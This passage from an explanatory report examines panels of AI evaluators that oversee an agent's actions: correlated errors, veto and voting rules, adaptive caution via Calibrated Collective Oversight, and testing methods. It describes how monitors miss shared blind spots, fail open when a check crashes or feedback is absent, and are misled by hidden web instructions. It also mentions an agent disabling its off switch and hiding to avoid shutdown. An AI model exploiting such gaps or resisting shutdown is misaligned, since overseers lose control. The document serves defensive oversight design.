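Better wording might have made the roles more distinct, so Ji rewrote the prompts automatically. On 120 new examples, the original panel scored 53.3%, and the best of seven rewrites scored 59.2%. The gain was similar, at 5 points, in a second test. The first result is not significant after correction for the seven rewrites tried, and repeated runs of the unchanged panel differed by about 3 points.

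The panel got 49 of the 120 examples wrong under every prompt. The best rewrite solved every example that any other rewrite solved, so combining all seven would not have helped. The only errors it fixed were cases where the original panel had declined to decide. In 40 of the 49 persistent errors, the panel rejected a claim that the evidence supported. If evaluators of the backup agent behaved this way, they would keep blocking safe deletions however the company worded their roles.

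Finally, Ji measured the correlation between the agents' errors:

| Pair | All benchmarks together | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.516 | 0.288 (WiCE) | 0.983 (Composed) |
| Skeptic and domain expert | 0.645 | 0.405 (WiCE) | 0.867 (Composed) |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.858 | 0.671 (VitaminC) | 0.927 (WiCE) |

The skeptic made some different mistakes from the advocate, especially on WiCE and SciFact, but the domain expert made mostly the same ones. Ji does not report separate correlations for the first round, so some of the similarity may come from the agents reading each other's arguments.

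### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics turns error correlation into a number of independent judges. Suppose every judge's errors have the same variance, σ², and every pair of judges has the same error correlation, r. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges would have an error variance of σ² / m. The two are equal when

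m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The three correlations in Ji's panel average 0.67, so the panel is equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.67), or about 1.3, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, because m, the equivalent number of independent judges, cannot exceed 1 / r, which is about 1.5 here.

The formula assumes that:

- every pair of judges has the same error correlation
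- all the judges are equally prone to error
- the judges answer the same question, and the system averages their verdicts

The first assumption is false for Ji's panel, but this hardly affects the result. Kohli's study of nine judges also used a version of the formula that allows the correlations to differ, and this version again gives about 1.3 for Ji's three correlations. The result varies more between benchmarks, from 1.1 on Composed to 1.4 on WiCE.

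The third assumption is a bigger problem for specialised evaluators, which answer different questions and may each be able to block an action. What matters then is how often they all miss the same harmful action. If two evaluators each miss a share p of harmful actions, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

For evaluators that each miss 10% of harmful deletions, this gives:

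| Correlation between misses | Harmful deletions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% |
| 0.67 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

When the correlation between two evaluators' mistakes is 0.67, the second evaluator catches only 3 of every 10 harmful deletions that the first one misses, compared with 9 if the correlation were 0. A company therefore needs to know how often a new evaluator catches what the others miss, which it can't tell from a high accuracy score alone.

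### Different models

The most common way to keep evaluators from sharing mistakes is to run them on models from different companies. This assumes that the models will make different mistakes, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with data from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

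Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did, but only by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

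*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. Kim and colleagues summarise it as finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. This is a bad sign for oversight, because companies will want their most capable models as evaluators.

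Kohli's panel shows that choosing judges from different companies may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Its nine judges came from seven model families and had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

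Changing the instructions did not help this panel either. With the prompt reworded or the order of the answers reversed, it was still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced that to 1.9. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks, so the difficulty of the items cannot fully explain why this panel's figure is so low.

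The models in these studies are now old, but newer and more varied judges show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. All five models judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same criteria.

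Despite their different designs, the language models often made the same mistakes as Jev and the Decider. When Jev was confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that sends the decision model's least certain cases to a language model. Even with the best possible threshold, this system beat the strongest single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive language models did not do better. The decision models were far cheaper, so the system could still save money.

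Some of this agreement may reflect problems with the human labels. Most of the judges gave lower ratings than the human raters, which could happen if the raters followed unwritten conventions. In that case, the judges would appear to make the same mistakes without sharing a real misunderstanding. The judges also rated texts rather than proposed actions, and nobody has measured whether evaluators of agents' actions are equally correlated.

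Using a separate model for checks, as MAS-Guard does, is still a reasonable precaution. But a company should choose that model by testing which mistakes each candidate makes, since the developer's name is a poor guide to them. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because Gemini's errors overlapped heavily with those of other judges.

### Different evidence

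If evaluators share mistakes because they read the same material, some of them need to read something different. Suppose 5% of backups are labelled incorrectly. Evaluators that rely on the labels will be wrong about all of those backups, whatever models they run on. An evaluator that opens the files and recognises four out of five wrong labels would leave 1% of backups with an undetected wrong label.

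Tools can give evaluators evidence that discussion cannot. For example, running code can show that a copy of a backup restores correctly. You et al. examined 34 judges that use tools and found that the most common tools were for running code and searching for information.

The case for giving evaluators different evidence rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Ji recommends it but did not test it. A study by You and colleagues compared five judges that gather evidence or work in stages on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. However, judges on those benchmarks mostly have to pick the answer people prefer, so there is often little outside evidence to find. The tests of MAS-Guard come closer to testing the idea, but the check that could read the agents' charters also answered a different question, so the extra information may not be the only reason it caught the attacks it did.

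Showing an evaluator less can also help, because hidden instructions in a web page could mislead every evaluator that reads it. Google's Chrome browser limits this risk for its built-in agent with a separate model called the User Alignment Critic. The critic checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, but it sees only a description of the action, not unfiltered web content. The classifier in Claude Code has a similarly limited view.

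Restricting an evaluator's view also hides facts it needs. An evaluator that sees only the user's instruction and the proposed command to delete a backup cannot be misled by a note in the backup that reads "safe to delete", but it also cannot discover that the backup holds invoices.

For the backups, the company could show two evaluators different information. One would see only the instruction and the command, and judge whether the user had authorised a deletion. The other would open the files and report what they contain. Since a malicious file could mislead the second evaluator, it should have read-only tools, and its approval alone should never be enough to allow the deletion. It should still be able to block the deletion.

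## Combining the verdicts into one decision

Suppose four evaluators read a proposal to delete one old backup. The constraint evaluator finds that the backup is more than seven years old, the value evaluator finds a net saving, and the escalation evaluator finds nothing unusual. All three return "allow". The risk evaluator searches for other copies, finds none and returns "block". The aggregation rule determines whether the agent deletes the backup.

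| Rule | How it treats these verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most restrictive verdict wins | One "block" outranks any number of "allow" verdicts | Block |
| Majority vote | Three to one in favour | Allow |
| Veto first, then majority | The risk evaluator's veto settles the case | Block |
| Majority first, then veto | The majority settles the case before the veto can apply | Allow |
| Weighted score | Risk scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.3, under a limit of 0.5 | Allow |
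| Strictest verdict, then a presiding agent that can only tighten it | The presiding agent cannot relax "block" | Block |

### The most restrictive verdict wins

MAS-Guard applies the strictest verdict. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system for company agents that does the same. The system ranks "deny" above "review" and "review" above "allow". The order in which the code reads the rules does not affect the verdict, so rearranging them cannot turn a denial into an approval. An action that matches no rule, or lacks a required document, goes to review.

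In a test on 60,000 synthetic cases, the full system wrongly allowed none. Without the priority for denials, it wrongly allowed 21%. The benchmark's correct answers follow the same logic as the system, so these results mostly confirm that the code works as designed.

A smaller test gives a better indication of how often the system sends acceptable actions to review. Two people independently labelled 150 cases. Both would have allowed 80 of the actions, but the system sent 30 of those to review. It did not wrongly allow any actions. Two standard policy engines made the same 30 errors, which suggests that the errors came from an overly strict written policy rather than from the ranking. Google's Gemma 4 31B, judging the cases by itself, sent only one of the 80 to review and also did not wrongly allow any actions.

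Verdicts often come with conditions, which the rule must also combine. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes keeping every condition, so if one evaluator sets a spending limit and another requires a person's approval, both apply. The approval meets only the condition set by the evaluator that required it, so a manager who approves a deletion cannot override a separate denial by the access-control system. The paper has no test results yet.

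A ranking of verdicts also has to include "revise". If "ask a person" ranks above it, someone may spend time reviewing a deletion that the agent was about to replace with a move to cheap storage. Letting the agent revise first is better, because the new proposal still goes to a person if necessary.

Together, the evaluators sometimes block every option. For example, one might forbid deleting the backups while another forbids exceeding the storage budget. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, escalates such cases. It also requires the company to declare before deployment how conflicts will be resolved, because nobody could audit a resolution that agents negotiated in conversation.

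### Majority votes and vetoes

Majority voting works well when judges answer the same question and are usually right. Specialised evaluators answer different questions, so three "allow" verdicts may mean only that the danger was outside what those three evaluators check.

A majority vote can also fail even when the judges all answer the same question, if they all lean towards approval. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge whether feedback on students' faulty programs was valid. Most models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

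The improvement may be smaller on new data, because the researchers chose the threshold of four using the same human labels. The veto still let through about seven in ten invalid items.

Missing votes distorted the majority rule's estimates but hardly affected the veto, which counted only explicit objections. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable verdict, and the majority rule treated these as votes against the feedback. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8 after the researchers repaired most of these outputs. Ignoring missing votes is dangerous when a veto governs an agent's actions, because a risk evaluator that crashes raises no objection.

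Giving every judge a veto also lets one mistaken judge overrule the rest. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 686 cases in which debating language models disagreed. Always siding with the minority corrected 175 answers but made 511 correct ones wrong. Those models all answered the same question, so a lone dissenter was usually wrong, whereas a lone specialist may be the only judge with the relevant fact.

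Even a veto with that record could be worthwhile if wrongly allowing an action costs much more than wrongly blocking one. Suppose the 686 cases were deletions and the minority always voted to block. The veto would prevent 175 losses of $194,000 each, or about $34 million, but it would also prevent 511 gains of $6,000 each, or about $3 million.

The order of the steps determines whether a veto has any effect. Ji's panel checked for two matching verdicts before it considered the skeptic's veto. With three agents and two possible verdicts, at least two agents always agree, so the veto could apply only when an agent gave neither verdict. The advocate and domain expert could outvote the skeptic even when the skeptic was right. Ji points out that rewriting the agents' instructions cannot change this.

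*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) used the opposite order to assess legal answers. If any of three judges labelled a point red, it was marked red. Otherwise, the majority decided. This method scored highest of the four tested, at 0.852.

### Weighted scores

Unlike a vote, a weighted score can reflect how serious each concern is. But low scores can offset a high one, as they do in AURA, and changing the weights does not fully solve this.

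In the opening example, the risk evaluator's score of 0.9 would raise the average to the limit of 0.5 only if that evaluator held at least half the total weight. At most two evaluators can each hold half, so no set of weights can give all four the power to block an action on their own. Lowering the limit to 0.3 would give them that power with equal weights, but it would also block any action that all four scored at a mild 0.3.

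Another approach is to give more weight to more accurate judges, though this cannot help when every judge is wrong. Kohli tried it on the panel of nine judges, even using the correct answers to set the weights. Neither this nor a standard statistical method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

A weighted score is more useful for ranking actions that have already passed every veto. For instance, the company could use it to choose between two kinds of cheap storage, where a slightly shorter delay might justify a slightly higher cost.

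### A presiding agent that can only lower the result

A presiding agent reads all the verdicts and can notice problems that no single evaluator sees, such as an approved deletion that depends on an unfinished copy.

A persuasive argument can lead the presiding agent to dismiss a valid objection. In *Minority Sentinel*, GPT-4o read the debates and could side with the majority or the minority. It corrected 70 wrong majority answers but overturned 94 correct ones, so the panel would have done better without it.

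*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) lets the presiding agent adjust the grade in only one direction. The system grades how ready an AI project is for use, from 1 to 9, based on a written description. One agent proposes a level from the evidence that the project works. Six others each check one area, such as data quality or legality, and cap the level at 9, 6 or 4. An agent may set a cap below 9 only if it can quote a passage that reveals a problem.

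Ordinary code takes the minimum of the proposed level and all the caps, including a cap of 7 for uncertified projects in regulated fields. A "chief expert" then reviews the case and proposes its own level, v. If the panel's minimum is m, the final level is

min(v, m)

The chief expert can therefore lower the result but never raise it. If the chief expert disagrees with a cap, the system records the objection, which helps developers find badly written instructions.

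For the backup agent, "lower" would mean "more restrictive". If the strictest verdict were "ask a person", the presiding agent could change it to "block" but not to "allow".

Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten graduate theses. For one, a single model given the whole rulebook assigned level 5 and applied no caps. RAIL's data-quality agent found a sentence stating that the validation data was unbalanced, and capped the thesis at 4. For another, the evidence agent proposed level 7 because the software was publicly available online, but a cap reduced it to 4.

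The test provides no evidence that the chief expert itself is useful, because it never lowered a result in the cases the researchers audited. Nobody had assigned correct levels to the theses, so a lower grade was not necessarily more accurate. RAIL took 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single model.

If an expert's reply is unreadable, RAIL assumes that there is no cap. This avoids marking down a thesis because of a software fault, but systems that oversee agents' actions should not use this rule. In a system that guards deletions, for example, the same fault would remove a safeguard.

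### Coverage and false alarms

The rules that let any evaluator block an action have a cost that grows with the panel. If each of four evaluators raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions, and their false alarms are independent, the share of harmless actions that the panel stops is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

Suppose a panel of four evaluators flags an action whenever at least one of them does, and each evaluator wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions. If their errors are independent, the panel will wrongly flag about 19% of harmless actions. With ten evaluators, it would be 40%. If the four always raised false alarms on the same actions, the panel's rate would stay at 5%, and if no two ever raised one on the same action, it would be 20%. To keep the panel's rate at 5% with independent errors, each of the four would need a rate of about 1.3%.

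The arithmetic for misses is different. If only one evaluator can detect a hazard, and it misses that hazard 20% of the time, the panel also misses it 20% of the time. The other three evaluators cover other hazards, so they can't catch what it misses. Adding a second evaluator that could detect the same hazard, with the same miss rate, would reduce the panel's misses to 4% if the two evaluators' errors were independent, or to about 15% if their errors had a correlation of 0.67, the average in Ji's panel.

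The next table compares several panels. It assumes that:

- 2% of proposed deletions are harmful, from four equally common hazards
- each evaluator can see one hazard, which it misses 20% of the time
- each evaluator stops 5% of harmless deletions
- all errors are independent, and no evaluator stops a harmful deletion by luck

A successful deletion gains $6,000, a harmful deletion loses $194,000, and moving a backup to cheap storage gains $5,000. The last two columns give the average value per proposal, depending on what happens after a block.

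| Panel | Harmful deletions missed | Harmless deletions stopped | Value if the agent gives up | Value if it moves the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four evaluators, three must agree to block | 100% | 0.05% | $1,997 | $2,000 |
| Four evaluators, any can block | 20% | 18.5% | $4,013 | $5,002 |
| Two per hazard, either can block | 4% | 33.7% | $3,746 | $5,491 |
| Two per hazard, both must agree to block | 36% | 1.0% | $4,425 | $4,537 |

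Majority voting is useless here because only one evaluator can detect each hazard and three evaluators never agree. The best alternative depends on what the agent does after a block. If it gives up, false alarms are expensive, so requiring both evaluators to agree before blocking is better. If it moves the backup instead, a false alarm costs only $1,000, so letting either evaluator block on its own is best.

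Four specialists with vetoes barely beat always moving the backups, a policy that is worth $5,000 and needs no evaluators. Sending split verdicts to human reviewers can also reduce the cost of false alarms, provided they have time to examine each case properly.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

The rules described so far have a fixed level of caution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a rule that adjusts its caution according to results. The method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, combines a penalty from research on side effects with an update rule from statistics.

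#### The penalty

The penalty comes from attainable utility preservation, a method that *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong goal. Such an agent might break something it will need once the designers correct the goal. The method gives the agent a set of extra goals and measures how much each action changes the agent's ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The agent's reward falls in proportion to the total change.

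The extra goals don't have to include the correct one. Breaking an expensive machine interferes with many goals at once, so even random goals can reveal the damage. In small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

The agent makes a new comparison with doing nothing at each step. If the agent instead compared the world with one in which it had never acted, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to cancel the penalty.

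Looking only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues' simplest agent disabled its own off switch because the penalty left out most of the later effects. Their remedy is to simulate several more steps before making the comparison. A one-step check could also miss a backup agent scheduling a deletion for next month, since nothing would change today.

Overman and Bayati replace the extra goals with scores from any set of evaluators. Let qᵢ(s,a) be evaluator i's score for action a in situation s, and let a₀ be the baseline action. The penalty is

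D(s,a) = |q₁(s,a) − q₁(s,a₀)| + … + |qₙ(s,a) − qₙ(s,a₀)|

No term can be negative, so a reassuring score from one evaluator cannot offset a worrying score from another, as it can in a weighted average.

#### The choice

Let U(s,a) be the acting agent's own score for the action. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s,a) − λD(s,a)

where λ sets the level of caution. Ties go to the baseline.

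For the backups, let U be the saving in thousands of dollars, which is 6 for deletion, 5 for cheap storage and 0 for keeping everything. Suppose deletion changes the risk evaluator's score by 0.6 compared with keeping everything, the escalation evaluator's by 0.5 and the other two by 0.1 each, for a penalty of 1.3. Suppose cheap storage changes two scores by 0.1 each on the same comparison, for a penalty of 0.2.

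| λ | Delete | Cheap storage | Keep | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0 | Delete |
| 0.5 | 5.35 | 4.9 | 0 | Delete |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 0 | Cheap storage |
| 10 | −7.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Cheap storage |
| 25 | −26.5 | 0 | 0 | Keep |

The choice changes from deletion to cheap storage when 6 − 1.3λ = 5 − 0.2λ, which gives λ = 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. It changes again when 5 − 0.2λ = 0, at λ = 25.

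#### The update

Nobody has to guess the right λ in advance. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and sets

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. With α at 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η and a safe step lowers it by 0.05η, so one loss offsets 19 safe steps.

The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which used it to adjust decisions directly, without first having to make the underlying predictions reliable. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot crossed an area full of pedestrians and adjusted how strongly it avoided them. It avoided collisions if the step size was large enough, but when the step size was close to zero, it adapted too slowly and hit people.

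The backup example has the same difficulty. With λ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, the agent would have to cause ten losses in a row before it stopped deleting. With a step size of 1, a single loss would raise λ to 0.95 and the agent would switch to cheap storage. One safe step would then lower λ to 0.90, and the agent would go back to deleting.

### What the method guarantees

Adding up the updates over n steps shows why the method works. The total change in λ is η times the sum of (loss − α), so

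average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (ηn)

The average can therefore stay far above α only if λ keeps rising. But there is a threshold, λ*, at which the penalty outweighs any possible gain and the system always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so λ then falls. It can never exceed λ* by more than one step of size η, which gives

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − starting λ) / η + 1) / n

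The last term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, under these conditions:

- the numbers of possible situations and actions are finite
- every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero
- the baseline is always available and never causes a loss
- every loss is between 0 and 1, and the system observes it immediately
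- the starting λ is no more than η above λ*

The bound can take a long time to become useful. In the backup example, λ* is 25. With a starting λ of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the last term is 251 / n, so after 1,000 decisions the bound guarantees only that the average loss is at most 30%. The bound comes within one percentage point of the 5% target after 25,100 decisions. A step size of 1 reduces that to 2,600 but causes the abrupt switching described above.

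The basic update also lets λ fall below zero after a long safe period. The formula would then reward actions for departing from the baseline. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum of zero for λ, and the guarantee still holds.

### The MACHIAVELLI experiment

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can gain by deceiving, stealing or causing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the acting agent. Five evaluators running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each available action for harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and trust.

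The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
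| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to the targets or below them. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target did not reduce the agent's reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the 10% target cut violations by 73% but also cut the reward by 24%.

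The measure of violations is weak because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the acting agent, identified the violations that determined both the baseline and the loss. Any deception it missed counted towards neither. The baseline scored 0% by definition. The loss as defined can also exceed 1, which the theorem does not allow. The experiment also did not compare the five specialists with a single general evaluator.

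On software tasks from SWE-bench, the method also kept harmful choices near the target rates, although the agent solved fewer tasks.

A grid simulation tested whether adjusting λ is better than fixing it. An agent had to reach a goal without harming animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. The agent with an adjusted λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with a fixed λ, at almost the same rate of harmful steps (about 23%). The adjusted agent explored more in winter, when the fixed agent often stood still.

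However, the method controlled how often the agent caused harm, but not how many animals each step harmed. In a sample run from each season, the adjusted version caused less harm than the unadjusted one in summer (61 against 88), but more in winter (55 against 19) and slightly more in total.

### Where the method breaks down

#### Losses that nobody observes

The update depends on knowing which actions caused harm. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the observed losses matter less over time if they average to zero, but a consistent bias does not fade. If the company missed half of its losses, the system could hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate was 10%.

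A feedback delay of up to d steps adds at most d / n to the bound. This is harmless when feedback arrives within a few steps. But a court might ask for a backup two years after the agent deleted it, when the agent has already made thousands of similar decisions. If the system treated the lack of feedback as evidence of safety, λ would fall throughout those two years.

#### Rare catastrophes

The guarantee covers only the average loss. A 5% target permits 50 full losses in 1,000 decisions, even if a single one would bankrupt the company. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

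The target can even be too lenient for ordinary risks. If 2% of deletions go wrong and the target is 5%, λ falls on average, so the agent keeps deleting even though each loss costs $194,000. The company would have to set the target well below 2%.

Applying vetoes first would be safer. Code could remove any deletion that breaks the retention rule or destroys the only copy, and the method could then choose among the remaining options. The guarantee still holds as long as the baseline remains on the list.

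#### Hazards that no evaluator sees

Adjusting λ is a slow way to correct for something the evaluators don't check. Suppose no evaluator opens the backup, so deleting it looks almost the same as keeping it and has a penalty of only 0.05. The system would then choose deletion until λ reached 120, which would take more than 1,200 losses with a step size of 0.1.

#### Actions that are better than the baseline

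The penalty counts improvements as well as harms, so making cheap storage safer can make the agent more likely to delete the backups. Suppose the company finds a cheap storage service with better encryption, which raises one evaluator's score by 0.4. The penalty for cheap storage then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the system prefers deletion until λ reaches 1.43 instead of 0.91.

Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise increases, because an agent about to be switched off can achieve more by hiding, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding. That reason is weaker when the scores measure the safety of a backup rather than the agent's own abilities, although an unusually high score could mean that the agent has fooled the evaluator.

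For scores that are hard to fool, the company could count only decreases. Overman and Bayati also prove a version of their result in which only harmful actions need a penalty, which must be at least κ. If B is the largest gain in U over the baseline, the system avoids every harmful action once λ reaches B / κ. The proof still holds when the penalty ignores improvements, provided that every harmful action lowers at least one evaluator's score by κ or more.

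## Testing the whole system

Every evaluator could work as intended while the system as a whole still deletes the wrong backup, or blocks so much that the agent gets nothing done. To find out, a company has to test the evaluators together:

1. Collect harmless and harmful actions and label each one.
2. Compare the panel with a single judge that uses the same model and the same computing budget.
3. Remove one evaluator at a time.
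4. For every version, measure misses, false alarms, completed tasks, delay and cost.
5. Repeat the measurements on cases that nobody used while building the system.

### Collecting labelled cases

Public test sets are a useful start. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists several, including R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise risk in recorded agent runs, and ATBench, which covers whole sequences of tool calls. The company also needs cases from its own logs and cases it constructs itself.

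The harmless cases should resemble the harmful ones. If every harmful case is a deletion and every harmless case is a file search, an evaluator could get a perfect score by blocking all deletions. A better pair is two requests to delete the same backup, where a verified copy exists in one case but not in the other. Two people should label each case independently, with plenty of time and any information about what happened afterwards.

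### A fair comparison with one judge

A panel of four evaluators makes at least four model calls, so if it beats a judge that makes only one, the extra computation may be the reason. The comparison is also unfair if the panel and the judge run on different models, as they did in Ji's study.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with several multi-agent designs, giving each the same total number of tokens for reasoning. One design, a panel, sent each question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic, and combined their outputs. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the panel 36.5%. With 100 tokens, the panel led 36.3% to 29.0%, but that was too few tokens for either system to reason usefully.

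Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a panel passes to whatever makes the final decision. Since the panel produces M from C, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) is how much information C provides about Y. A judge that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as any panel. Real models overlook details in long records, and Tran and Kiela accept that a panel may then do better. The argument also fails if an evaluator can read something the single judge cannot, such as the contents of a backup. A fair test gives the single judge the same files and tools as the panel, so any difference in results comes from using separate evaluators.

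The company should also run the single judge several times and take a vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate between small models beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tasks, but the advantage disappeared against a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found small gains over such a vote on a set of exam questions. With a similar amount of computing, debate beat the vote by 1.3 points, and a design that combines models in layers beat it by 2.7.

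Studies of judges are also mixed. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, the best single judge 89.55% and the best debate 87.04%. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), replacing a jury of four models with one of its members lowered success on coding tasks from 61.1% to between 59.0% and 60.5%, but the jury made four judgements and the single model made one. None of these studies had evaluators judge an agent's proposed actions from separate standpoints, so the company cannot rely on them to predict how well its own panel will perform.

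### Removing one evaluator at a time

Kachuee and colleagues switched off parts of MAS-Guard to see what each contributed, and a company can do the same with its evaluators. For each one, it should count the harmful actions that only that evaluator caught and the harmless actions that only that evaluator stopped.

Suppose the agent moves a backup to cheap storage whenever an evaluator blocks its deletion. Catching a harmful deletion then saves $199,000, and blocking a harmless one costs $1,000. Ignoring running costs, an evaluator with a veto is worth keeping if it causes fewer than 199 extra false alarms for each extra harmful deletion it catches. The company has to adjust the ratio of false alarms to catches measured in testing for how common harmful deletions are in practice, because they usually make up a much higher share of test sets.

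Removing evaluators one at a time can hide overlap. If the constraint and risk evaluators both catch deletions of the only copy of some data, removing either one leaves the other to catch them, and the company might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. It should also try removing pairs that often object to the same actions.

If the evaluators don't see each other's verdicts, the company can calculate most of these results by reapplying the aggregation rule to the stored verdicts. It needs to rerun the tasks only to measure how many the agent completes.

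### False alarms when harm is rare

The miss rate and the false alarm rate do not show how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a panel catches 95% of harmful actions and stops 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the panel catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless and it stops 4,995 of those. The share of alarms that are right is

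95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, 95% of the same panel's alarms would be right. Catching every harmful action would barely help in practice, since the share would rise only to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Harmless actions stopped | Alarms per 100,000 actions | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
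| 0.1% | 195 | 48.7% |

If each of the 5,090 alarms led to a $50 review, the reviews would cost about $2,700 for each harmful action caught. That is much less than the $199,000 saved by catching a harmful deletion, but reviewers may stop looking carefully when 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

The number of tasks the agent completes helps show whether it can recover from false alarms or gives up. The company should record the delay from the slowest checks as well as the average delay, particularly if the system lets an action through when a check times out. The cost should include reviewers' time.

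### Unseen cases and sample size

Developers adjust prompts and thresholds until the system does well on the cases they are working with, so its score on those cases overstates how well it will do on others. The final test has to use cases that the company set aside at the start. If someone changes a threshold after seeing the result, the next test has to use new cases.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 300 independent harmful cases is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

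m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If a system misses none of 300 harmful cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. If the 300 cases are split equally among four hazards, the limit for each hazard is about 4%. If they are rewordings of only ten situations, they may provide little more evidence than ten cases, which would put the limit at about 26%.

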